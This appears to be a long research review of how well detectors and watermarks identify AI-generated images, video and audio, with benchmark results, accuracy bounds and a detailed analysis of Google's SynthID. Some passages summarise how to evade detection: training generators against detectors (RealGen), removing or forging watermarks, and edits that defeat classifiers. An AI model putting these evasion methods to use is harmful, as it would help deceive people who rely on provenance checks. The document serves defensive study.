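In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between free and paid tools on political deepfakes that had circulated since 2018. No academic or government detector reached an AUC of 0.75. Paid tools did better but often classified fakes as real.

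Deepfake-Eval-2024 is good evidence that high scores on older academic tests don't carry over to the media that people want checked. It is weaker evidence about why scores drop, because its generators, subjects, languages and sound quality all differed from those in the older tests.

### Generated speakers

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on five-second clips of one person speaking, such as a politician at a podium or a guest in a studio. The set has 271 real clips and 2,420 clips from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. A model wrote a description of each real clip, and the generators made new clips from the descriptions. Three generators also made clips starting from the real clip's first frame.

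One study tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. On CelebDF++, a newer collection of face swaps and animated faces, their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. On DF26, the AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, and the detector that had scored best on CelebDF++ did no better than guessing.

Some results were worse than guessing. On clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, the detector Effort had an AUC of 0.14.

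These detectors were trained on altered faces but tested on entirely generated scenes, so their failure may have as much to do with the type of fake as with its quality. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators but stayed at about 0.70 on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Training on another new generator, Wan 2.2, barely changed the average AUC, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it. Newer training data can help a great deal, but a developer may not know in advance which generator to train on.

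People also did worse on the new clips. In 232 sessions, volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted clips from DF26 and two older collections:

| Collection | Fakes identified | Real videos identified |
|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Shykula and colleagues describe the volunteers' 52.6% detection rate as near chance, which understates how well they did. The volunteers called only 24% of the real DF26 clips fake, so guessing at that rate would have caught only 24% of the fakes. They did fall to about that level on the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame, catching 25%, yet three of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.80 or higher on those clips. People caught 77% of the Grok Imagine fakes, while the best detector reached an AUC of only 0.67 on them. Evidently, a fake can lose its visible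 faults but keep measurable ones, or the reverse.

Other studies find that people do poorly, though the results vary with the material. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips and were right 60% of the time. They identified 43% of the clips made from text and 79% of those made from a still image, whereas in DF26 the clips made from images were generally harder to detect. For audio, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

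### Other explanations for the falls

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. They matched these with real images of similar subjects and saved every image as a JPEG. Most of the detectors performed close to chance, and three of them caught at most 0.2% of the fakes. Compression by platforms can weaken the traces that detectors rely on, but it can't easily explain these results.

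After training on 12,660 images from the collection, the detector that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 improved from 53% accuracy to 85%, and AIDE improved from 50% to 87%. The JPEG compression had evidently left enough information in the images to separate real from fake, but the original detectors had not learned to use it.

Detectors miss some AI images because they appear in screenshots. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included 126 AI images surrounded by other material, such as the text of a post. Cropping out the surroundings raised the share that the detector AIDE caught from 12% to 35%. For the nine other visual detectors, the share changed by less than ten percentage points, and none of the ten caught more than 38% of these images even after cropping.

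Subject matter also affects accuracy. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, background music lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned audio detectors by about 18%, and overlaid text lowered the accuracy of image detectors by 9%. But the studies that matched the subjects of real and fake images still found large drops in accuracy. Chandra and colleagues found that, without fine-tuning, two video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models. Fine-tuning on a set that included such videos cut the gap to about 5%, which suggests that unfamiliar generators caused much of the gap.

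Labeling errors would have to be very common to produce the fall in CONVEX. If RINE still caught 75% of AI images in late 2025 and flagged 31% of real ones, about 80% of the images labeled AI-generated would have to be real to bring its measured detection rate down to 39%. The manual check found disagreement on 9%. Labels are even less of a problem in the studies of art and generated speakers, because the researchers made the fakes themselves.

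The choice of hard cases is a stronger explanation, at least for why some scores are so low. People sent files to TrueMedia.org because they could not tell whether the files were real. Yu and colleagues chose 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many in support of false claims, and 638 photographs of related subjects. All ten visual detectors scored lower on this set than they averaged on eight other benchmarks. The detector with the best average fell from 95.0% to 60.6%, with accuracy on real and fake images weighted equally, and caught only 23% of the fakes in this set.

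Some of those fakes were small edits to real photographs. In one, somebody removed two parked vehicles and submitted the picture as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. Even a detector that recognizes the generator's output in other images could miss such an edit, because most of the picture is real.

The art study used the new generator's output without selecting the most convincing images, so hard cases don't explain the falls in performance there. They could explain part of the fall in CONVEX if note writers got better at spotting subtle fakes over time. But CONVEX also leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, which may be harder still.

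### Detectors that held up

Some recent detectors have done well on generators they were not trained on. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.974 for its detector, FOX, across 14 such generators.

FOX is a slightly modified version of DINOv3, the general-purpose image network that Liu and colleagues also used. The researchers trained it on fakes for a single pass through the data, saved versions along the way, and kept the one that did best on a separate collection of images from other sources. Choosing the version this way guards against a common problem, in which further training makes a detector better on familiar fakes but worse on unfamiliar ones.

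FOX's AUC of 0.974 is strong, but it doesn't show how many fakes FOX would catch at a fixed threshold, and the generators in the test may have been new to FOX without being recent. The classifiers in the art study also had high AUCs, yet they missed over 40% of the new fakes. Averaging AUCs over separate generators can also make a detector look better than it is. In *When AUC Misleads*, Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) found this problem with deepfake detectors on seven datasets. A detector may rank the files well within each dataset but give the fakes in one lower scores than the real files in another. It will then do worse when the datasets are mixed, as they would be on a news feed.

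More varied training data also helped the detector introduced in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, which averaged 90.4% accuracy over 55 test sets. In the same comparison, another detector, SAFE, scored above 95% on three benchmarks and about 50% on three others.

Retrained detectors have sometimes been less accurate outside their own training collection. The best one in AIGI-26 was 88.5% accurate on new images from the 26 generators it had trained on, but only 69.8% and 68.3% accurate on two other recent collections.

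General-purpose models have performed fairly well on circulating images. In WildAIGC-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. If 10 of 1,000 files were fake, it would catch 6 and wrongly flag about 16 real ones. This is a much better balance between catching fakes and avoiding false alarms than most specialist detectors offer.

Part of this success doesn't depend on artifacts. Kimi K3, another general-purpose model, correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign had survived the wildfire. These models also use captions and other clues around a picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped the surroundings out of the 126 images, Gemini's true positive rate fell from 78% to 60%. Knowledge of events won't go out of date just because generators improve, but it is less useful for judging a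 plausible picture of a very recent event.

### Real pictures with false captions

Most of the misleading media in CONVEX was real but miscaptioned. Among images, 60.2% were miscaptioned, 23.3% edited and 16.3% AI-generated. Among videos, 75.6% were miscaptioned, 9.3% edited and 12.8% AI-generated. The entries cover only posts that somebody wrote a note about, so the shares may differ for misleading posts in general.

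A perfect detector of synthetic media would label a real photograph as real even if its caption were false. Someone who shares an old photograph of a flood as if it were taken yesterday could cite that result as evidence. Checking the caption requires finding out where and when the photograph first appeared. The labelers for Deepfake-Eval-2024 often did this with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies online.

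AI-generated images are a growing part of the problem, and they are overrepresented among viral posts. Chrysidis and colleagues counted a post as viral if it was in the top 1% for likes, reposts and replies that month. On average, AI-generated images' share of viral image posts was 1.56 times their share of all image posts, while the ratio for miscaptioned images was 0.91. If these ratios are applied to the overall shares, about a quarter of viral images would be AI-generated and more than half would be miscaptioned.

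## Why better generators make detection harder

Detector decay can mean three things. A cue may have disappeared, as abnormal blinking partly did when deepfakes improved. An outdated classifier may miss traces in new fakes that a retrained one could find. Or fakes may have become so similar to real files that even the best possible detector makes more mistakes. Developers can look for a new cue or retrain an old classifier, but no redesign can recover information that the file no longer contains.

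There is good evidence that single cues disappear. For example, some face swaps carried over a pulse, so detectors could not identify them by its absence. The measured declines in detection on newer fakes, including those on images from X, mostly involve classifiers that nobody had retrained. These declines can't show whether the classifiers were out of date or the information that distinguishes fakes from real media had disappeared.

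When a detector fails on images from new generators, retraining can help show whether the images lack the information needed to detect them or the detector isn't using it. In *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the detector RINE that was 71.7% accurate on images from 19 recent generators. They trained it further on fewer than 300 images from each generator, about 2,900 AI images that fact-checkers had written about, matching real photographs, and a small sample of its old training data. Its accuracy rose to 92.1%, so the images did contain enough information for better detection. The detector's AUC was already 0.91 before the update, so part of the problem was a badly placed threshold.

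A generator's age may matter less than whether the detector's training data covered it. *LLMTrace* (2025), a study of AI-written text, found that one detector did better on newer language models than on older ones, probably because its training data included few examples from the older, smaller models.

There is much less evidence that the best possible detector has become less accurate. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) estimated the gap between human and AI writing and found that it shrank as language models advanced. For images, a test of any one detector shows only that the best possible detector is at least that good. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained five detectors on the same data and tested them on 14 generators released after December 2024. The detectors' average AUCs ranged from 0.825 to 0.934, so anyone who had tested only the weakest one would have underestimated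 how detectable the images were.

### The limit on any detector

A camera and a generator each have some probability of producing any given picture. Statisticians call each set of probabilities, taken over all possible pictures, a distribution. Even if we knew both distributions exactly, the best a detector could do is choose the source more likely to produce the picture, and it would still be wrong whenever the picture came from the other source.

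Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the distributions of fakes and real photographs are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no picture could come from both. For any group of pictures, we can compare the share of fakes that fall in it with the share of real photographs that do, and TV is the largest difference for any group. If 70% of fakes and 10% of real photographs fall in one group, and no other group has a bigger gap, TV is 0.6.

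A detector that answers yes or no is simply choosing a group of pictures to call fake. The gap for that group is the detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With equal numbers of real and fake files:

accuracy = ½ × true positive rate + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The difference in the last line can't be larger than TV, so:

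best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

In the example, the best accuracy is 80%. This limit is a standard result in statistics, and Blau and Michaeli (2017) used it in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* to define how realistic an algorithm's images are. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives the same limit for text and stresses that it comes from the evidence, so no classifier can exceed it. Changing the evidence can raise the limit. A watermark, for example, adds a detectable signal to AI output, which increases TV.

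Now suppose that a detector measures only one thing, such as the strength of a fine texture. The values for real photographs form a bell curve. The values for fakes form another of the same width, with its center *d* standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one of the center.) The best threshold is halfway between the two centers. The detector then misses only the fakes that fall more than *d*/2 below the average fake, and wrongly flags an equal share of the real photographs. This gives:

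| Difference between centers (*d*) | TV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 54% |

A generator that reduces the difference from 2 to 0.2 makes this measurement almost useless. Retraining wouldn't help, because the threshold is already in the best place.

In practice, nobody knows the distributions of human and AI content, and there are many of each. Schnell points out that human writing varies by writer and genre, while AI writing varies by model, prompt and later editing, and that all of these change over time. The same is true of pictures. A large total variation distance between press photographs and one generator's output is little evidence of a large distance between filtered selfies and the next generator's output.

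### Combining many weak traces

A detector can measure many traces in one picture. Suppose there are 100 traces that vary independently, each with an average difference of only 0.2 units between fakes and real photographs. When the measurements are added up, the average fake scores 100 × 0.2 = 20 units above the average real photograph. The random variation grows only to √100 = 10 units, because the individual variations partly cancel out. The total therefore separates the two groups by 20/10 = 2 standard deviations, and the best accuracy is back to 84%. With 400 such traces, it would be about 98%.

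*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes a similar argument about text. As long as some difference remains between human and generated text, the total variation distance (TV) approaches 1 exponentially fast as a detector gets more independent samples from the same source. *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (2019) treats each pixel of an image as an independent measurement. If that were true, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations in each of a million pixels would allow 84% accuracy.

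Neighboring pixels are usually alike, though, so they aren't independent. The paper assumes independence to make detection easier than it really is. Even a 0.1 correlation between every pair of the 100 traces would limit the best accuracy to about 62%, and adding more traces of the same kind would hardly improve it. A detector therefore needs traces that differ from each other, not just a large number of them.

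*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) provides some evidence that such traces exist. Pandey compresses a suspect image and decodes it again to look for traces of the decoder that many generators use as their last step. A picture that came from the same decoder hardly changes, while a photograph changes more. Pandey combined a detector based on this idea with SimLBR, a classifier trained on AI-generated images. At a false positive rate of 5%, the two detectors separately caught 79% and 85% of the fakes in one benchmark, and together they caught 92%. In another benchmark, they caught 75% and 80% separately and 92% together. The two detectors must have used at least partly different information.

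### The ETH Zürich paper

*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a generator became perfect, a detector could do no better than always naming the more common source. A perfect generator would produce every possible image exactly as often as it occurs among real ones. The total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images would then be 0, and a file would contain no information about where it came from. With equal numbers of real and fake files, the detector would be right half the time. If 10 files in 1,000 were fake, it could be 99% accurate by calling every file real, but it would catch no fakes.

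The researchers, from ETH Zürich, also ran experiments with imperfect generators. They trained a separate diffusion model on each of 19 collections of images, including handwritten digits, medical scans and pictures of food. They then trained six classifiers to distinguish each model's output from the originals. They measured each collection's complexity by how much it shrank when compressed as a PNG file.

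Fakes of medium complexity were the easiest to detect. Average accuracy across the six classifiers was 76% to 82% on the four simplest collections, 95% to 99% on the next five, and 80% to 91% on the eight most complex. Aczel and colleagues suggest that the generators learned the simple images almost perfectly, while the variety in the complex collections hid their mistakes.

Higher resolution also helped the classifiers. On a collection of organ scans, all six became very accurate when the images were 128 pixels wide instead of 32. The larger fakes matched the real scans less closely, probably because the generator reproduced fine detail poorly. The improvement is also consistent with weak traces adding up, since a larger image has more places for them.

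The title claims more than these experiments show. Nobody improved the generators in response to the classifiers, so there was no arms race to observe, and Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that they captured "only a snapshot". The best classifier was a standard image network that the researchers fully retrained on each collection, and it scored between 93.8% and 100% on all 19. It was 99.9% accurate on the food pictures, one of the most complex collections, so the variety of those pictures hid the generator's mistakes only from weaker classifiers. By the formula above, that accuracy implies a TV of at least about 0.998.

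The generators were small and most of the images were only 32 pixels wide, so the scores don't apply to current commercial tools. Aczel and colleagues expect detection to fail eventually because they expect generators to approach perfection. Their proof shows what would follow from perfection, but not that generators will get close to it.

### Does anyone have a reason to remove the traces?

How closely generators imitate real media depends partly on what people want from them. The argument that artifact-based detection tends to decay has three premises: a faker gains nothing from keeping a trace, training for realism tends to remove traces, and detectors need samples from a new generator before they can adapt.

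Fakers gain nothing from keeping a trace. A central bank will spend money to keep its watermark working, but nobody who makes fakes will do the same for an artifact. The best objection is that fakers may have no reason to remove a trace either. The decoder trace that Pandey studied is invisible, so removing it wouldn't make a picture look better, and most people who post AI images have probably never heard of it.

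Such a trace can still disappear by accident. When Pandey used the exact decoder from each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, the test caught 94% to 100% of their images at a false positive rate of 5%. With nearly identical decoders, it caught 7% to 42%. The official release of SDXL, one of these models, includes two slightly different decoders. Pandey first tried the wrong one and caught 7% of the images, then tried the other and caught all of them. A small update made for unrelated reasons could therefore defeat a detector that relies on the old decoder.

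People who share files can also damage the evidence without meaning to. Resizing an image once and saving it as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered the performance of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points.

### Does training for realism remove them?

GANs are the clearest case, since the generator learns directly from a detector's successes. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, applied the same idea to FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model. They rewarded it when two existing detectors scored its pictures as real, with a further reward for following the user's description. For comparison, they also trained it with two models of human preference, PickScore and HPSv2.1. They then evaluated the results with Effort, a detector that had played no part in the training, and asked GPT-5 to choose the more realistic picture from pairs of generated images and real photographs:

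| Reward used in training | Effort's average "real" score (out of 100) | Generated image chosen over a real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14.9 | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 12.8 | 23.0% |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 19.1% |
| Detectors | 31.7 | 43.4% |

Learning to evade two detectors also helped against a third, Effort. Effort flagged more than half of the real images in the REALIS tests, so the size of its scores means little, but the increase suggests that the training removed traces that several detectors use.

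The best objection to this premise is that companies tune generators to please people, which isn't the same as matching every statistic of real photographs. This test supports that objection, since tuning for human preference made the pictures look more realistic to GPT-5 but slightly easier for Effort to detect.

Tuning can even add visible faults. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator with rewards for attractive pictures, for matching the description, and for both. The reward for attractiveness led to unrealistically bright colors, and every reward they tried produced faults such as duplicated limbs. They also tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty image and one clean one. HPS, a widely used preference model, scored the clean image higher only 53% of the time,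 and none of the eight did so more than 68% of the time. A reward model the researchers designed to penalize such faults reached 80%, so developers can correct the problem once they notice it, but they have less reason to correct faults that customers can't see.

To match the distribution of real photographs and bring TV down to zero, a generator must reproduce their variety as well as make each picture realistic. A generator that produced only ten flawless portraits would fool most viewers, but a detector that had seen those ten could catch every copy.

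### Do detectors need samples from each new generator?

Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, found that major changes in generator design were a problem mainly when a new kind of model first appeared. Once a detector has trained on a generator's images, it can recognize them fairly easily. People who use a new generator therefore have a period when its images are harder to detect. *Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection* (2026) proposes a way to adapt detectors with unlabeled images, which could shorten that period, but someone still has to obtain images from the new generator.

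The best objection is that some detectors do well without training on any actual fakes. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes a deepfake detector trained on 25,000 real images and 25,000 fakes simulated from them. Its average AUC was 0.913, higher than those of leading detectors trained on actual deepfakes. Pandey trained a detector on 5,000 real photographs and copies of them passed through a decoder. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 87.5% of the fakes in a standard benchmark, compared with 85.3% for SimLBR, which had trained on 162,000 fakes. On images collected from the web, however, Pandey's detector caught only 34% of the fakes, while SimLBR caught 84%.

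These methods use knowledge of how people make fakes instead of samples of them. They imitate one step, such as blending a face into a picture or decoding a compressed image, so a generator that skips that step may escape detection. Other detectors may have the same weakness, even if their developers didn't intend it. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested general-purpose detectors on photographs in which AI had filled in one area. The detectors responded to traces that compression and decoding had left across the whole picture, and failed to locate the part that AI had generated. If many detectors rely on the same trace, one change in how generators work could defeat them all.

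*Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to detect newer fakes using old examples. The researchers trained a simple classifier on features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, using fakes from only one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Its average accuracy on four collections of images from the internet was 94%, compared with 64% for the same classifier on the older DINOv2. They think the main reason is that DINOv3 was trained on web images that already included many AI-generated ones, although they didn't run a controlled test. If they are right, DINOv3's training data included unlabeled examples of newer fakes. Images from a new generator would then remain somewhat harder to detect until they had spread online and a new general-purpose network had been trained on them.

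A new generator's head start over detectors may be small if it resembles older generators. Pantsios and colleagues simulated updating the detector RINE every three months during 2025. The first update, which used data only up to March, raised RINE's accuracy by about 26 percentage points on FLUX.2, a generator released that November. The test included only about 31 FLUX.2 images, so the gain amounts to about eight more fakes caught.

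## The SynthID watermark

A company that runs a generator can deliberately add a mark to its output and build a program to read it, instead of relying on traces the generator leaves by accident. Google DeepMind launched SynthID, the most widely used system of this kind, in August 2023. By October 2026, Google was reporting more than 180 billion marked images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

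### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID adds its watermark after a picture has been generated. Gowal and colleagues describe two neural networks, an encoder that changes the pixels slightly and a decoder that later scores how likely a picture is to carry the mark. The decoder needs neither the unmarked original nor the prompt. Neither network depends on which generator made the picture, so Google can use one system for all its current and future image generators.

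Developers train the two networks together. For each training picture:

1. The encoder makes a marked copy.
2. Software applies random edits, such as cropping or compression, to the copy and the original.
3. The decoder scores both.
4. An automatic procedure adjusts both networks so that marked pictures score higher and unmarked ones lower.

In symbols, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, *x* is a picture and *t* is a random edit. Training looks for the E and D that minimize the average of

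error(D(*t*(E(*x*))), "marked") + error(D(*t*(*x*)), "unmarked")

while keeping the visible difference between *x* and E(*x*) below a set limit.

The encoder and decoder have the same goal, unlike the generator and discriminator in a GAN, which have opposite goals. Training therefore settles on a signal that the encoder can add and the decoder can still find after the edits.

Raising the limit on visible differences makes the mark easier for software to read but also easier for people to see. StegaStamp, an older watermark, withstood several kinds of edit as well as SynthID did in Google's tests, but it left the most visible faults of any method. The SynthID team compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, aiming for a mark so faint that they could do little better than guess which was which. Outside raters also looked for faults in single pictures, and SynthID added the fewest. Some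 pictures, such as nearly uniform ones, have little detail to hide a mark in, so the designers can choose to leave them unmarked.

The mark can also carry a message, such as a code for the company whose service made the image. SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Reading the whole message is harder than detecting the mark. If the decoder got each bit right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, it would read all 136 correctly about 25% of the time. SynthID scores the presence of the mark separately, so a file can count as marked even if its message is unreadable.

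### Why the mark doesn't fade as images improve

SynthID's decoder is a network that learned what to look for through training rather than from written rules. The following illustration replaces SynthID's algorithm with a much simpler, invented watermark that is easier to calculate with.

Suppose a detector checks 400 positions in a picture. A secret key specifies whether each one should be slightly lighter or slightly darker than its surroundings. An unmarked picture has no connection to the key, so each position has a 50% chance of matching. That gives an average of 200 matches, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. To mark a picture, the company adjusts the pixels until about 60% of the positions match, which raises the average to 240.

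The detector calls a picture marked if it has at least 230 matches. This is three standard deviations above the average for unmarked pictures and about one below the average for marked ones. If editing damages the mark and cuts the match rate to 55%, the average falls to 220, and the threshold is now one standard deviation too high. Treating the counts as bell curves gives:

| Picture | Average number of matches | Share called marked |
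|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 200 | about 0.1% |
| Marked | 240 | about 85% |
| Marked, then edited | 220 | about 16% |

This calculation doesn't depend on how realistic the picture is. Before marking, a photograph and a flawless fake would both match the key half the time, and the same nudge would raise either to 60%. The keyed test would still catch 85% of marked files from the perfect generator in Aczel and colleagues' proof. With this in mind, Gowal and colleagues designed the training on the assumption that marked and unmarked pictures come from the same source, so the decoder can't succeed by learning what AI images look like.

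Editing is a threat, though, as the fall from 85% to 16% shows. Spreading the mark over more positions can help. With 1,600 positions and a threshold still three standard deviations above chance, the detector would catch about 84% of the pictures edited down to a 55% match rate. But a small picture has less room for a mark, and cropping removes part of it.

### Tests on edited images

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit, including rotation, filters, added text and compression, first at random strengths and then at the strongest setting they allowed. They set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the strongest edits. The table compares SynthID-O's true positive rate with that of WAM, a watermark from Meta that came second overall:

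| | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 100% | 100% |
| All edits, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% |
| All edits, strongest setting | 99.7% | 83.4% |
| Combinations of edits, strongest setting | 98.1% | 56.0% |

The images were real photographs, so the decoder could not have relied on generator traces. This is good evidence that the watermark works on images as realistic as any generator could make.

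The exact percentages are less reliable. Google tested its own product and chose the edits and how strong they could be. It also trained the networks to withstand a wide range of such changes, while running the competing watermarks at their default settings. Online, a picture may go through several apps and platforms in a row, which may be why some copies of the fake Maduro picture had no readable mark.

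Any detector of this kind also needs a threshold that holds up on real traffic. Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing a picture's score with the scores of images known to be unmarked:

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unmarked images)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the suspect picture, the *p*-value is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If the detector calls a picture marked only when the *p*-value is 0.1% or less, it will wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of unmarked pictures, provided the comparison images resemble the ones people submit. A similar comparison with marked images lets the detector return no verdict when the result is unclear. Google can update both sets of images without changing the watermark.

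SynthID also has audio and video versions. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the audio version puts its signal in the sound wave, while the video version marks each frame and treats the soundtrack separately. A checker may therefore find a mark in ten seconds of a video's soundtrack and none in its frames, for example if someone added a cloned voice to real footage.

### Adoption and the public detector

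A watermark is of limited use if only one company adds it. SynthID's biggest expansion came on May 19, 2026, when OpenAI announced that images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would carry the watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents SynthID as a backup for signed records of origin, which are more detailed but easier to lose. OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio on July 31.

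At first, people had to know which company's checker to try, because Google's Gemini recognized only marks from Google's tools and OpenAI's website recognized only OpenAI's. Google had a separate SynthID Detector, but in May 2025 only selected testers could use it. On October 7, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that anyone could now use it. The detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* adds that Apple will join "soon". Google had also named the voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter in May, but the detector's front page doesn't show its logo.

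For an image, the detector reports only whether it found a mark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments have one (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). The result for an image therefore can't distinguish a generated picture from a photograph with one small AI edit, the trick Young and colleagues describe. OpenAI warns users of its checker that a detected signal doesn't confirm that content is accurate or in the right context.

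The 180 billion figure measures how much SynthID is used, not its coverage, because it leaves out unmarked AI media and doesn't show how many watermarks are still readable after people share the files.

### Marks on GPT-Image-2 images

The 18% coverage figure for GPT-Image-2 comes from a July 2026 study, *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. Its author, Junade Ali of the Alan Turing Institute, also ran 200 real photographs through OpenAI's checker, which found SynthID in none of them, compared with 36 of the 200 AI images. Grouping the AI images by the date of the post explains most of the low figure:

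| Posted on X | AI images | With a readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| April 21–24, 2026 | 145 | 0 |
| April 25–28, 2026 | 55 | 36 (65%) |

OpenAI had evidently started adding the mark by April 25, more than three weeks before it announced the change. The 18% is therefore an average over days when no image had a mark and days when most did.

Even the 65% doesn't measure how well the mark survives sharing. Some of the 19 unmarked images from the later period may have been made before the change and posted afterward. OpenAI may also have introduced the mark for some users before others. Some images may not have come from GPT-Image-2 at all, and X had stripped the signed records that could have confirmed their source. A commercial classifier from Hive labeled 168 of the 200 images as AI-generated, but listed GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of only 117.

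The absence of false alarms in 200 unmarked images is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%, the upper end of Ali's 95% confidence interval. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the rate Google used in its tests, a study would need about 3,700 unmarked images with no false alarms. Rijo reports that people make about a million SynthID checks a day. A million unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms at 0.1% and 18,000 at 1.8%. Google describes false alarms as very rare but publishes no rate for its public detector.

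At least one of the four classifiers in the study also caught each of the 36 marked images. The watermark therefore didn't find any additional fakes, but it did provide a different kind of evidence. One of those classifiers wrongly flagged 19% of the photographs, so its verdict alone would be open to doubt. Requiring at least two of the five methods to agree caught 91.5% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 2% of the photographs.

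### Removal and false marking

Everyday edits damage a watermark by accident. Gowal and colleagues also consider attackers who want to remove a watermark, put one on a genuine file, change its message or steal the networks behind it. How hard these attacks are depends largely on the attacker's access. They are harder for someone who can only submit pictures to a website than for someone who has a copy of the decoder.

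SynthID's designers call perfect security impossible and aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive. SynthID withstood some of the weaker ready-made removal tools in their tests, but their published detection rates cover only the 30 everyday edits. Those rates don't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed.

*Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, cites one group that removed similar invisible watermarks without harming the picture, and another that found basic alterations could weaken SynthID itself. The second finding seems to conflict with Google's results, but *Beyond Generation* gives no detection rates to compare with them. The mark on the fake McConnell photograph survived screenshots, so at least some everyday copying leaves it readable.

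Researchers have also forged watermarks. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2024), Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues made real images register as watermarked. They tested other watermarks, so their success rates don't carry over to SynthID. But forgery would be especially damaging to a system that people trust because its false alarms are rare. A person whose real photograph came back marked would have trouble convincing anyone that it was real.

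SynthID has some protection against forged marks. Its designers trained it to tie each mark to the image that carries it, so a mark copied from one image should not work on another. Google could also keep a compact fingerprint of every image it generates and accept a mark only if the image matches one of them. A genuine photograph with a forged mark would fail the fingerprint check. But storing fingerprints costs money, and false matches become more common as the collection grows. Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping the fingerprints for a limited time, which would leave older images without this protection.

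### Limits on any watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that an attacker can remove any watermark, whatever its design, without a significant loss of quality, even if the detector is secret. This assumes that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good and can vary it without spoiling it. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as AI improves.

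Saberi and colleagues proved a related limit for faint marks. After certain attacks, a detector must miss more marks, raise more false alarms or both, and the limit is stricter for fainter marks. In the keyed test, for example, if an attack cut the match rate to 51%, the average marked picture would have 204 matches. The threshold would have to drop from 230 to 204 to catch half of these pictures, and the detector would then flag about a third of all unmarked pictures.

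*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tests the first proof's assumptions on AI-written text. The attacks removed the watermark only 26% of the time, and the rate fell to 10% after people checked that the text was still good. The automatic judges of quality were often wrong, and the altered texts kept traces of where they came from. The assumptions therefore didn't hold well for the attackers tested, though this doesn't refute the proof, which applies only when they hold. The results may be different for images, because viewers can easily overlook small changes to pixels, whereas changing one word may change what a sentence means.

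Another reply is that Gowal and colleagues aim to make attacks take a lot of resources. A proof that removal is possible doesn't show that it is easy, and many people who post AI images won't try to remove the watermark. This is a good argument for using watermarks to label ordinary AI content, but a weaker one for relying on them against a government or a professional fraudster, who may need only one convincing picture and can spend time on it.

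Unlike an artifact, a watermark doesn't disappear just because generators improve. It lasts until someone removes it or accidentally damages it, though better AI can make it easier to remove.

### Secret and public detectors

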